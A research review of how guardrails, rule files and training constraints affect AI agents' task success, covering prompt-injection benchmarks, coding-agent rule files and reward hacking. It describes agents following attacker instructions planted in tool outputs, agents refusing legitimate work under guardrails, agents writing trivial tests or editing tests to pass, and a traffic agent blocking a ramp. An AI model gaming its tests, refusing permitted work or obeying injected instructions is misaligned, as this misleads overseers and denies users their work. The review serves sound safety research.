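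These are the percentages of users' tasks that the agents completed under attack. Agent Security Bench (ASB) plants the attacker's instructions either directly in the user's request or indirectly in a tool's output:

| Agent | Test | No defence | Reminder only | Guard stops run | Guard gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 26.9 | 29.0 | 20.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o | ASB, direct | 12.5 | 28.1 | 2.8 | 18.9 |
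| GPT-4o | ASB, indirect | 48.0 | 46.4 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AgentDojo | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASB, direct | 18.8 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASB, indirect | 52.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 58.1 |

Stopping the run lowered task success in all six comparisons, while feedback raised it, though sometimes by almost nothing. The unweighted average completion rate was 33 percent with no defence, 27 percent when the guard stopped the run and 40 percent with feedback.

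But agents that were only reminded of the user's request averaged 38 percent task success, so the reminder alone might provide much of the improvement. It did little for safety, though. On AgentDojo, the attacker's task succeeded in 54 percent of GPT-4o's runs with the reminder, compared with about 1 percent with feedback.

All of these agents were under attack. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions may neglect the user's task, so a guard that returns it to that task can improve both safety and performance. Such an improvement recovers performance lost to the attack, and it does not show that the guard would help an agent that isn't under attack.

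### Feedback that asks for a new plan

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a guard called TRIAD that can let a tool call through, tell the agent to refuse the whole task, or request a new plan that leaves out the harmful part. The agent gets up to three revisions at each step, and the guard checks each one. One revision was enough for 93 percent of the requests for a new plan.

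TRIAD raised average task success on Agent Security Bench from 28 to 69 percent across four agents, while the attackers' success rate fell from 74 to 10 percent. With an untrained version of the guard model in the same loop, agents completed only 26 percent of the tasks, because it often returned an instruction to refuse when they could have continued safely. The opportunity to revise therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself.

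Some of the gain may come from a hint in the message that has little to do with safety. When TRIAD prompts the agent for a new plan, the message also includes a list of the tools the agent has already used and a suggestion to consider a different one. Tasks on this benchmark typically require at least two particular tools in the right order. An unguarded agent might also have done better with the same hint.

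When Sun and colleagues removed the attacks, agents with TRIAD performed almost as well as unguarded agents. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, TRIAD lowered the four agents' scores on harmless tasks by 8 to 14 points. Much of the loss came from unnecessary refusals. The guard also increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

Sun and colleagues could not reproduce the consistent benefit that Mou and colleagues reported. They tested the ToolSafe system on three agents, each under direct and indirect attacks. ToolSafe lowered task success in three of the six comparisons, in one case from 58 to 10 percent. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference from TRIAD partly to ToolSafe's generic hint to try a safer tool. ToolSafe was also designed for agents that write their tool calls in an older text format, which made it unusable with GPT-5.1 and might have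 caused problems with other recent models.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ToolSafe's guard model on a newer agent, Qwen3.6-35B, in *StepGuard*. The guard raised the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 89.7 to 92.8 percent. But it lowered the rate from 73.3 to 70.0 percent on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable situations, and from 70.9 to 58.4 percent on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. A strong agent seems to have less to gain from correction, while a false alarm can still make it fail a task.

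### A guardrail with no measurable effect on completion

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own company's guardrail on 400 scenarios involving finance, health data, email, files and system administration. They ran each scenario on four models, for 1,600 runs per condition. Unsafe tool calls occurred in 10.6 percent of runs without a guardrail and in 7.1 percent of runs with checks on tool calls and a chance to revise the plan.

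Task completion barely moved. It was 70.2 percent without a guardrail, 70.8 percent with checks alone and 71.3 percent with checks and revisions. (A figure caption in the same paper gives completion rates of 34 to 38 percent, so the true level is unclear, but the caption also describes them as stable.)

One reason may be that the agents rarely used the feedback. They attempted only 31 revisions in the 1,600 runs, so even if every revision had turned a failed task into a completed one, the completion rate would have risen by only about 2 percentage points. None of the 31 led to a different unsafe call. The experiment shows that this guardrail did little harm to completion, but it is a weak test of whether feedback helps agents finish their tasks.

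### The prohibition, the message and the extra attempt

After reading the agents' conversations, Hong and colleagues suggested that error messages help agents find a permitted solution. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their guardrails blocked a bad call, explained the problem and gave the agent another attempt all at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of the explanation.

Blocking a tool call probably helps on its own only when the agent should have done nothing. If the task needs a different action, stopping the run guarantees failure, which fits the losses Mou and colleagues found.

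Letting a model try again can help even without telling it what went wrong, at least with written answers. Verma and colleagues took 426 answers that had failed their quality checks and let the models retry up to three times. Without feedback, 49 percent of the answers eventually passed, compared with 60 percent with feedback. The comparison is somewhat biased towards feedback, because the same evaluator wrote the comments and graded the new answers.

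The content of a guard's feedback seems to matter more when tool calls are under attack. Mou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on the indirect attacks. When the agent received only a safety rating, it completed 52.5 percent of its tasks, almost the same as with no guard (52.3 percent). With the full analysis, it completed 58.1 percent. Perhaps a bare rating isn't enough because the attacker's instruction is still in the conversation and the agent follows it again, whereas a random mistake in a written answer is less likely to recur.

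So most of the gain that the scoring doesn't explain probably comes from the message and the agent's chance to act on it. This is tentative because the best evidence comes from one agent under one kind of attack. An agent that has merely forgotten an airline's rule might need only a bare denial to make it check.

A better experiment would save the conversation just before the first call that a guardrail would block, and continue it in five ways:

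| Condition | Does the call run? | What the agent receives | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | Yes | The tool's normal result | Yes |
| Stop | No | Nothing | No |
| Bare denial | No | "Denied" | Yes |
| Explained denial | No | The rule it would break | Yes |
| Warning | Only if the agent repeats it | The rule it would break | Yes |

Starting from the same saved point matters because, as Sankar and colleagues noted, two runs of the same task can diverge before a guardrail does anything. Hong and colleagues have already rewound conversations this way to detect violations, so the method is practical. Researchers would need to run each continuation many times, and they should report task completion both with and without counting violations as failures.

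Comparing stopping with a bare denial would measure how much agents gain from being able to continue, and comparing the bare denial with the explained one would measure how much the message helps. The warning gives the agent the same information as the explained denial but leaves the forbidden action available, much like the rule files that coding agents read. If agents finished as many tasks with the warning as with the explained denial, the gain would come from the information, and the prohibition would be needed only for safety.

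## Do written rules help coding agents, and does their content matter?

Rule files for coding agents are warnings of this kind because the agent reads the rules but can still break them. In the largest study of such files, an agent solved 64 percent of programming tasks with expert-written rules and 50 percent without any, but rules picked at random did just as well as the expert-written ones. Much of that gain probably comes from one unusually low baseline. The content of a rule clearly affects what an agent does, and a rule that clashes with the task can lower the agent's score a lot. Safety measures that did raise coding agents' task success usually added something besides prohibitions, such as new tools or error messages.

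### How an agent reads its rules

A coding agent uses tools to search and edit files and run commands. When someone starts Claude Code in a project folder, the program looks there for a file called CLAUDE.md and adds its contents to the model's input. Other agents look for other file names, such as AGENTS.md. Any rules in the file therefore accompany the user's request in every session.

For *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 of these files from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and extracted 25,532 rules. About 65 percent of the rules gave details about a particular project, such as where to find a password. Only 3 percent were safety rules, such as a ban on changing unrelated files.

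Agents generally follow what the files contain. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that contradicted the existing code in four open-source projects. Without the rule, none of 120 attempts produced working code in the style the researchers wanted, but 117 did when the instruction file included the rule.

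So the content matters for how agents write code. It is harder to tell whether rules help agents complete more tasks.

### Random rules did as well as expert ones

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The agent edits the project's code and succeeds if the edited code passes the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6 on every task three times without rules. They kept 58 tasks that it had solved once or twice, because tasks that an agent always or never solves can't show whether rules help.

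The whole study took more than 5,000 runs. In the main experiment, the agent tried each of the 58 tasks once with each kind of rule file. "Gained" and "lost" count the tasks that changed from failure to success, or the reverse, compared with having no rules:

| Rule file | Tasks solved | Gained | Lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | – | – |
| Random community files | 63.8% | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
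| Expert-written rules | 63.8% | 14 | 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular community files | 60.3% | 18 | 12 | 0.361 |
| Rules for another kind of programming | 58.6% | 15 | 10 | 0.424 |
| Rules for the right kind of programming | 56.9% | 11 | 7 | 0.481 |
| Popular files with shuffled sentences | 56.9% | 13 | 9 | 0.523 |
| Unconverted CLAUDE.md files | 56.9% | 15 | 11 | 0.556 |

They also tested 18 expert rules on 35 tasks by removing one rule at a time. With all 18, the agent solved 65.7 percent. Removing any of three rules lowered this by more than 5 points:

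- Do not refactor (reorganize) unrelated code: 20.0 points.
- Do not install new dependencies, meaning outside software packages: 8.6 points.
- Do not modify unrelated files: 5.7 points.

Removing any one of four other rules raised success by more than 5 points. These rules told the agent to follow the existing code style (14.3 points), read the test files (14.3), handle edge cases (11.4) and preserve backward compatibility (8.6). All four harmful rules were instructions to do something, while the three helpful ones were prohibitions.

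Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is *priming*, in which having any rules at all makes the model work more carefully, which would explain why random and shuffled rules helped. The second is *pruning*, in which a capable agent already knows how to fix bugs, so instructions distract it, while prohibitions keep it from wasteful detours. They compare such prohibitions to potential-based shaping, but only as a metaphor.

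The priming explanation implies that the content of the rules is unimportant, while the pruning explanation implies that it is crucial. Both could be partly true, but the study's figures support each only weakly.

### One low baseline

None of the seven rule files did significantly better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on all seven doing better, which has a probability of $(1/2)^7$, or about 0.008, if each comparison is an independent coin toss. But all seven comparisons use the same baseline run, so they are not independent. If the agent happened to do badly in that run, all seven rule files would look helpful.

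The first baseline was probably low by chance. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent without rules solved 60.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues report this as an average over three seeds, although their total number of runs is only enough for one. The seven rule files in the first experiment averaged 59.6 percent, which is no gain over this second baseline.

The second experiment also varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. The agent solved 66.7 percent of tasks with 50 rules, so a small benefit is still possible, but the differences between conditions were not significant ($p = 0.23$). With a single rule, the success rate varied by up to 17 points depending on which rule the researchers drew.

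The 35-task experiment gives even less reason to expect a benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested the agent without rules five times on those tasks, and it solved between 68.6 and 74.3 percent of them. With all 18 expert rules, it solved 65.7 percent. Expert rules seemed to raise the score by 14 points in the first experiment, but here they seem to lower it by between 3 and 9 points.

Even if the original gain were real, it would be only 1.6 percentage points over all 500 tasks in the benchmark. The increase from 50.0 to 63.8 percent on 58 tasks is eight more solved tasks, and Zhang and colleagues report that rules made no difference on the tasks left out of that set.

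### Why tasks with middling success are tricky

The way Zhang and colleagues chose their tasks creates another problem, *regression to the mean*. When someone selects cases because of a noisy measurement, the next measurement tends to be closer to the usual level, even if nothing has changed.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy tasks, each of which an agent solves 90 percent of the time, and 50 hard ones that it solves 10 percent of the time. Researchers run every task three times and keep those that the agent solved once or twice. By chance, about 27 easy tasks and 13 or 14 hard ones pass this screen. The agent solved 54 percent of these tasks during the screening, but it will solve about 63 percent on the next run, because most of them are easy tasks. If the researchers add a rule file before that run, they might credit the rules with a 9-point gain.

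The 35-task experiment shows this kind of rise. The agent had solved each task only once or twice in three tries, yet it solved about 72 percent of the tasks when it tried again without rules.

This should not bias the main experiment if its baseline was a fresh run, because the success rate would then rise both with and without rules. Zhang and colleagues count the baseline runs separately from the screening runs, which suggests they were fresh. In that case, the low figure of 50.0 percent was bad luck. Running each condition several times would have greatly reduced the effect of such luck.

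Gloaguen and colleagues avoided this selection problem by running four agents on every task in two benchmarks, one with 300 SWE-bench tasks and one with 138 newer tasks from less popular projects. Compared with having no file, files written by language models lowered success by 0.5 points on the SWE-bench tasks and 2 points on the newer ones. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points on the newer tasks. None of these differences was significant.

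Agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the model-written ones ($p = 0.038$), so the files' content may matter a little. The model-written files raised costs by at least 20 percent, mainly because the agents ran more tests and explored more of the code. In a sense, the agents worked more carefully, as priming predicts, but this did not help them solve more tasks. But many of these files are largely project descriptions, so they are not a direct test of prohibitions.

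### Are prohibitions better than instructions?

The evidence for a split between helpful prohibitions and harmful instructions depends on which rules are counted. The p-value of 0.029 comes from only seven of the 18 rules, because Zhang and colleagues left out the 11 whose removal changed success by 5 points or less. With 35 tasks, a change of 5.7 points is two tasks, and the five measurements without rules differed from each other by as much. Raising the threshold to 10 points gives a p-value of 0.25, and a test that needs no threshold gives about 0.13.

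The other two prohibitions in the set did not help. Removing either the ban on unrequested documentation and formatting changes or the ban on changing the project's build settings led the agent to solve one more task.

The ban on refactoring has the best evidence ($p = 0.016$), although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not stay significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. With only the other 17 rules, the agent solved just 45.7 percent of tasks, far fewer than with no rules at all. If its effect is real, the ban might therefore mostly undo harm from the other rules, in which case it would do little for an agent that has no rule file.

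The rule against installing dependencies gave contradictory results. It seemed to help in the removal test. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 tasks that it normally solved, the agent failed four tasks under this rule, which was among the three worst.

Chance could explain this too. The agent failed two of the 17 tasks when it retried them without rules. If every task has a 12 percent chance of failure whatever the rule, then two or three of 18 rules with no effect should coincide with four or more failures, and the study found three. The researchers chose these tasks because the agent had solved them, so its success rate was likely to fall through regression to the mean, this time in the other direction.

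It is also unclear whether the wording of a rule matters or only its meaning. "Make minimal, targeted changes" is an instruction, but it means nearly the same thing as the ban on refactoring. Without that instruction, the agent solved only one fewer task. A better experiment would write each rule as both an instruction and a prohibition, and run each version many times. Zhang and colleagues compared files that each contained ten rules of one type. The agent solved 60.3 percent of tasks with safety rules and 63.8 percent with rules about process, such as running the tests, but the differences between types were not significant ($p = 0.55$).

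### Rules that change the task

A rule can seriously hurt an agent's performance if it requires something that the task does not. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, four agents built features for small web servers, with and without a one-page rule file. Hidden tests then checked the code. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.0 percent of these tests without the file and 67.7 percent with it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

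The loss came from a conflict between two rules. Agents had to require a unique key with any request that someone might repeat, so that a customer's payment sent again after a lost connection, for example, would not take effect twice. They also had to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI added the key requirement to parts of the server where the task had not mentioned it. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed.

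Codex CLI's choice was reasonable, since the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The result depends on the tests, which scored the extra protection as a mistake. This scoring is the reverse of a benchmark that counts broken safety rules as failures, and it can make a safety rule look more harmful to performance than it is.

The study also included a neutral file of about the same length with no specific rules. Codex CLI passed every hidden test with that file, so its loss came from the content of the rules, not from having a file to read. The neutral file also controls for priming, but the agents' scores were too close to 100 percent to show a benefit. Each agent tried each project only once in the main comparison, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

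More demanding requirements can lower success even when they don't conflict. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the same web service under increasingly strict technical requirements. At the lowest level, the agents only had to use a particular web framework (a standard set of building blocks for a server). Higher levels also prescribed the code structure, the database and the library for accessing it. The required behavior was the same each time, and 291 checks tested it.

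Among the eight agent-model combinations that did reasonably well at the lowest level, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels, with drops ranging from about 14 to about 45 points. Dente and colleagues gave a program a score of zero if it broke a requirement, but the average drop was still 28 points without that penalty.

Most of the difficulty came from the database. Requiring PostgreSQL, a common database system, lowered scores by 19.3 points on average, and requiring the simpler SQLite lowered them by 14.3. The prescribed code structure lowered scores by 9.1 points, and the library for accessing the database had almost no additional effect.

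These are engineering requirements, so the experiment does not show that safety rules have the same effect. Engineering requirements also make the program itself harder to write, which may be why Dente and colleagues found a steep decline with a few requirements while Zhang and colleagues found no decline with up to 50 rules. Many general rules, such as "write clear code", describe what a good agent does anyway.

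### Safety rules with alternatives and tools

Three systems combine safety rules with other kinds of help. AgentGuard (Dai and Wang, 2027) comes closest to a plain list of prohibitions. Its 15 guardrails come from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. Each describes when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions and a safe alternative. For example, an agent fixing a bug must not change the test that exposes it, and should fix the code and rerun the test instead. The agent loads only the guardrails that fit its current work, and nothing enforces them.

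Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 tasks, three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The success rate rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent with the guardrails ($p = 0.002$), but to succeed, the agent had to handle the trap correctly and avoid all improper actions, as well as complete the legitimate work.

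The agent completed all the legitimate work in 42.0 percent of runs with AgentGuard, compared with 49.0 percent without it. This decrease could be due to chance ($p = 0.20$), but the agent also skipped or refused legitimate work in 19.3 percent of guarded runs, which it did not do without AgentGuard. AgentGuard therefore made the agent safer but no better at the rest of the task, even though it gave the agent alternatives.

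New tools had a more promising effect. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built a benchmark of coding tasks in which agents might overstep their limits, for example by changing unrelated files. They then tested several ways to prevent this. A language model judged whether the agents had completed their tasks, and its verdicts agreed with those of human reviewers 72 percent of the time. These are the completion rates for two agent programs, both using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

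| Addition | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 59.9% |
| Written rules | 56.0% | 53.1% |
| Five new tools | 47.4% | 61.2% |
| Enforced permissions (Progent) | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Rules and tools chosen for each task (CODE-KIT) | 76.1% | 75.2% |

Written rules alone lowered completion for both agents. Do and colleagues call these permission rules, but their example tells the agent to inspect relevant files, which is an instruction. The new tools helped agents trace connections between files and make precise edits, such as changing one function without rewriting the whole file. Giving an agent all five tools at once sometimes led it to pick the wrong one.

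The full system, CODE-KIT, uses a separate language model to choose rules and tools for each task. It raised completion by 8 points for one agent and 15 for the other, and also reduced improper actions. But the agents had better tools and another model's help in choosing them, so these gains are not evidence that the restrictions themselves improved performance. The agent in OpenHands could also bypass the new tools, because it still had its ordinary file editor and command line.

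Progent, an existing system that enforces permissions while the agent runs, provides better evidence for restrictions. With Progent, completion rose by 3 points for smolagents and 10 for OpenHands. Do and colleagues did not separate the effect of blocking an action from the effect of the agent learning that the action was blocked, so the reason for the gain is unclear.

### Turning a rule file into checks

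Rules may also help more if a program checks whether the agent follows them. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) converted the rule files of 12 Python projects into 788 checks. Some block forbidden commands, and others inspect the agent's code for banned patterns or misplaced files. When a check fails, the agent gets corrective feedback that identifies the broken rule and has up to five rounds to fix the problems.

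Sharma tested this system, ContextCov, on 300 SWE-bench tasks. An agent that only read the rule file solved 53.0 percent of them, and the same agent with ContextCov solved 57.3 percent ($p = 0.031$). The agent solved 22 tasks only with ContextCov and nine only without it.

A third version received up to five rounds of comments from another language model instead of coded checks. It solved 52.3 percent, slightly less than with the rule file alone. The extra rounds alone therefore don't explain the gain, though unhelpful comments could have cancelled out any benefit of more chances.

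It is less clear that following the rules made the code better. Without the checks, the agent solved 55 percent of the tasks where its final code followed all the rules, and 49 percent where it did not. ContextCov increased the number of rule-following solutions from 201 to 265. If those 64 extra solutions had the same advantage, the agent would have solved about three more tasks, but it solved 13 more. This is a rough estimate, since the tasks in the two groups may differ in difficulty. Still, much of the gain may have come from the error messages prompting the agent to recheck its work, rather than from following the rules.

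## If the reward is flawed, can a constraint bring the agent closer to what people want?

People want a coding agent to write code that works, but an agent rewarded for passing a project's tests can sometimes pass by editing them. When a reward is flawed in this way, a constraint can lower the agent's measured score and still leave people better off. Researchers have found large gains of this kind in simulations where they knew the true goal, and one company reports a similar gain for a coding agent. But the gains usually depend on someone knowing roughly where the reward goes wrong. In one well-known experiment, stopping training early worked just as well as a constraint.

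### A traffic controller that blocks the ramp

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a simulated highway on which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true goal is short commutes for everyone. A designer might reward average speed instead, a sensible proxy reward because higher speeds normally go with shorter commutes. But an agent trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramp, so cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramp stood still.

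*Reward hacking* is when an agent earns a high measured reward in a way its designers did not want. Laidlaw and colleagues define it by comparison with a *base policy*, such as driving a car much as people do. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes the proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy.

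### What a constraint has to remove

An agent's measured return $\tilde J(\pi)$ is its true return $J(\pi)$ plus some false reward $F(\pi)$, which is whatever the proxy pays for that people do not value. If $\pi_u$ is the policy trained without a constraint and $\pi_c$ the policy trained with one, then

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\pi_u) = \underbrace{\big[F(\pi_u) - F(\pi_c)\big]}_{\text{false reward removed}} - \underbrace{\big[\tilde J(\pi_u) - \tilde J(\pi_c)\big]}_{\text{measured reward lost}}.$$

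By the subset argument, the measured reward lost cannot be negative for perfect learners, but the true return can still go up or down.

Suppose the ramp-blocking agent scores 100 points, of which 20 are true reward and 80 are false. With a rule against stopping on the ramp, the agent finds a policy that scores 70, of which 65 are true. The measured score falls by 30 and the false reward by 75, so the true reward rises by 45. Suppose instead that the designer gives the self-driving cars a very low speed limit, and the agent scores 40, of which 15 are true. The measured score then falls by 60 and the false reward by only 55, so the true reward falls by 5.

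A constraint therefore helps only if it reduces false reward by more than it reduces measured reward. The rule about the ramp does this because its author knows the trick. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such constraints only move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. A designer who foresaw the blocked ramp could have corrected the reward instead. More general limits are meant to avoid this problem by restricting the agent without naming a particular trick.

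### More optimization, worse answers

The best-known measurements of the problem come from chatbots. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when the chatbot optimizes such a score too far. Human ratings were too expensive, so the study replaced them with labels from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies.

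One way to optimize a proxy is *best-of-n selection*, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ puts more pressure on the proxy. Gao and colleagues measured this pressure with the *KL divergence*, a number that is zero when the selected answers follow the same distribution as the starting model's and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n selection, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, then the true reward follows

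$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model.

With the illustrative constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward is 0.9 at $d = 1$, peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$, and falls back to 0 at $d = 10$, where the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. Reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion answers per question, while the largest experiment used 60,000 ($d \approx 3.2$). Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results of that larger experiment.

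Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the formula $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The decline after the peak is called *overoptimization*. Training the reward model on more data made this decline milder. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits newer methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model.

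### Limiting how far the model moves

The curve suggests constraining the chatbot to stay close to its starting model. Developers commonly do this by subtracting a *divergence penalty* from the reward. In the worked example, the true reward would be 2.5 if the penalty held the model at $d = 5$, but 0 if the model continued to $d = 10$.

But in this experiment, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no advantage over stopping training at the right time. At any given divergence, models trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but the same true reward as models trained without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still give better results than training for too long.

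Coste and colleagues (2023) later found a better use for the penalty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they cautiously combined several reward models instead of relying on one. This method and a small divergence penalty together prevented overoptimization in reinforcement learning without reducing performance. In best-of-n selection, the cautious combination improved performance by up to 70 percent.

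But a constraint aimed at one known flaw can fail. Chatbots often learn to write longer answers because their training favors length. In the 2024 study of direct methods, a correction for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Stopping each reward at its turning point

Developers sometimes combine several rewards, each of which stops being useful above a different level. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to keep each reward from rising past that level. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether its reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other automatic measures of text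 quality.

This average first rose and then fell as either reward increased. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the best pair of reward values and trained the model to reach both without going past them, while staying as close as possible to the starting model. This is a form of the cost-budget method.

Over five runs, the constrained model did better than one trained on a fixed mixture of the two rewards with an ordinary divergence penalty. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent higher or lower made the results worse.

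The kind of constraint also mattered. Another version maximized both rewards but put a ceiling on each, and it did worse, probably because its training was unstable. All these methods need some access to the true measure to find the turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find them and gave the standard method ten runs for tuning too, so the comparison was fair. But a developer who can check the true measure that often could also use it to decide when to stop training.

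### Staying in familiar situations

A hacking policy usually reaches situations that the base policy rarely or never encounters. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize an agent for visiting unfamiliar combinations of states and actions, and this penalty acts as a soft safety constraint.

They prove a guarantee for this approach. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the agent's improvements over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations. Then

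$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$, the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy reward improves by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward must improve by at least 0.375. If $\chi^2 = 9$, the bound is $-0.375$, so the true reward might have fallen.

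A constraint that compares only the agent's actions with those of the base policy can miss harmful behavior. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time acts almost like the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar eventually leaves the healthy range. A penalty on differences between the states reached under the two policies catches this.

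Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
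| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents trained with the chi-squared penalty beat both the base policy and the unpenalized agent in every environment. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalty closed about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. It closed only 11 percent in the pandemic task, where the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy reward omits the political damage they cause. The tomato-watering agent even beat its counterpart trained on the true reward, perhaps because the base policy also helped it explore.

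These experiments include a fully unconstrained agent for comparison, which the robot experiments rarely do. However, all five tasks had proxy rewards that an agent could hack, and the base policy supplied knowledge about sensible behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer usually can't measure so freely. The table doesn't include an agent whose training was stopped early, so it's unclear how much of the gain early stopping would have given.

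*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. Its method optimizes the agent's performance under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

### Rare but enormous errors

A divergence penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes huge errors. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers contains a phrase that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. If training produces a chatbot that gives such answers 1 percent of the time, its average reward rises by 10 points. The penalty is tiny because the chatbot's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, yet 99 percent of its answers are no better than before.

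In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty but are no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful.

The chi-squared divergence is much larger for the overrated phrase, at about 100 instead of 0.08 for the same change in the chatbot's answers. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, though, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty (16.94 versus 16.81). The reward model's errors may have been light-tailed, which could explain the small difference. Kwa and colleagues found that errors looked light-tailed in the reward models they tested.

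### Removing the reward for long schemes

Some hacks take several steps. An agent might disable a camera, which earns no reward, so that it can cheat later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to remove the incentive for such schemes without having to recognize them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, training credits each action only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$, so the agent learns to choose

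$$\arg\max_a \big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big].$$

The overseer bases approval on how useful an action is likely to be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones made up of steps that look sensible to the overseer. MONA restricts what training optimizes and leaves every action available.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the totals, 1.5 and 1.9, so it favors trivial tests. MONA leaves the later code score out of the reward for writing tests, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favor trivial tests.

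Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests and earned the higher measured reward, while the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither had seen. Both agents had the same feedback, so MONA's shorter horizon caused the difference. But Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they note that this may have affected how it learned.

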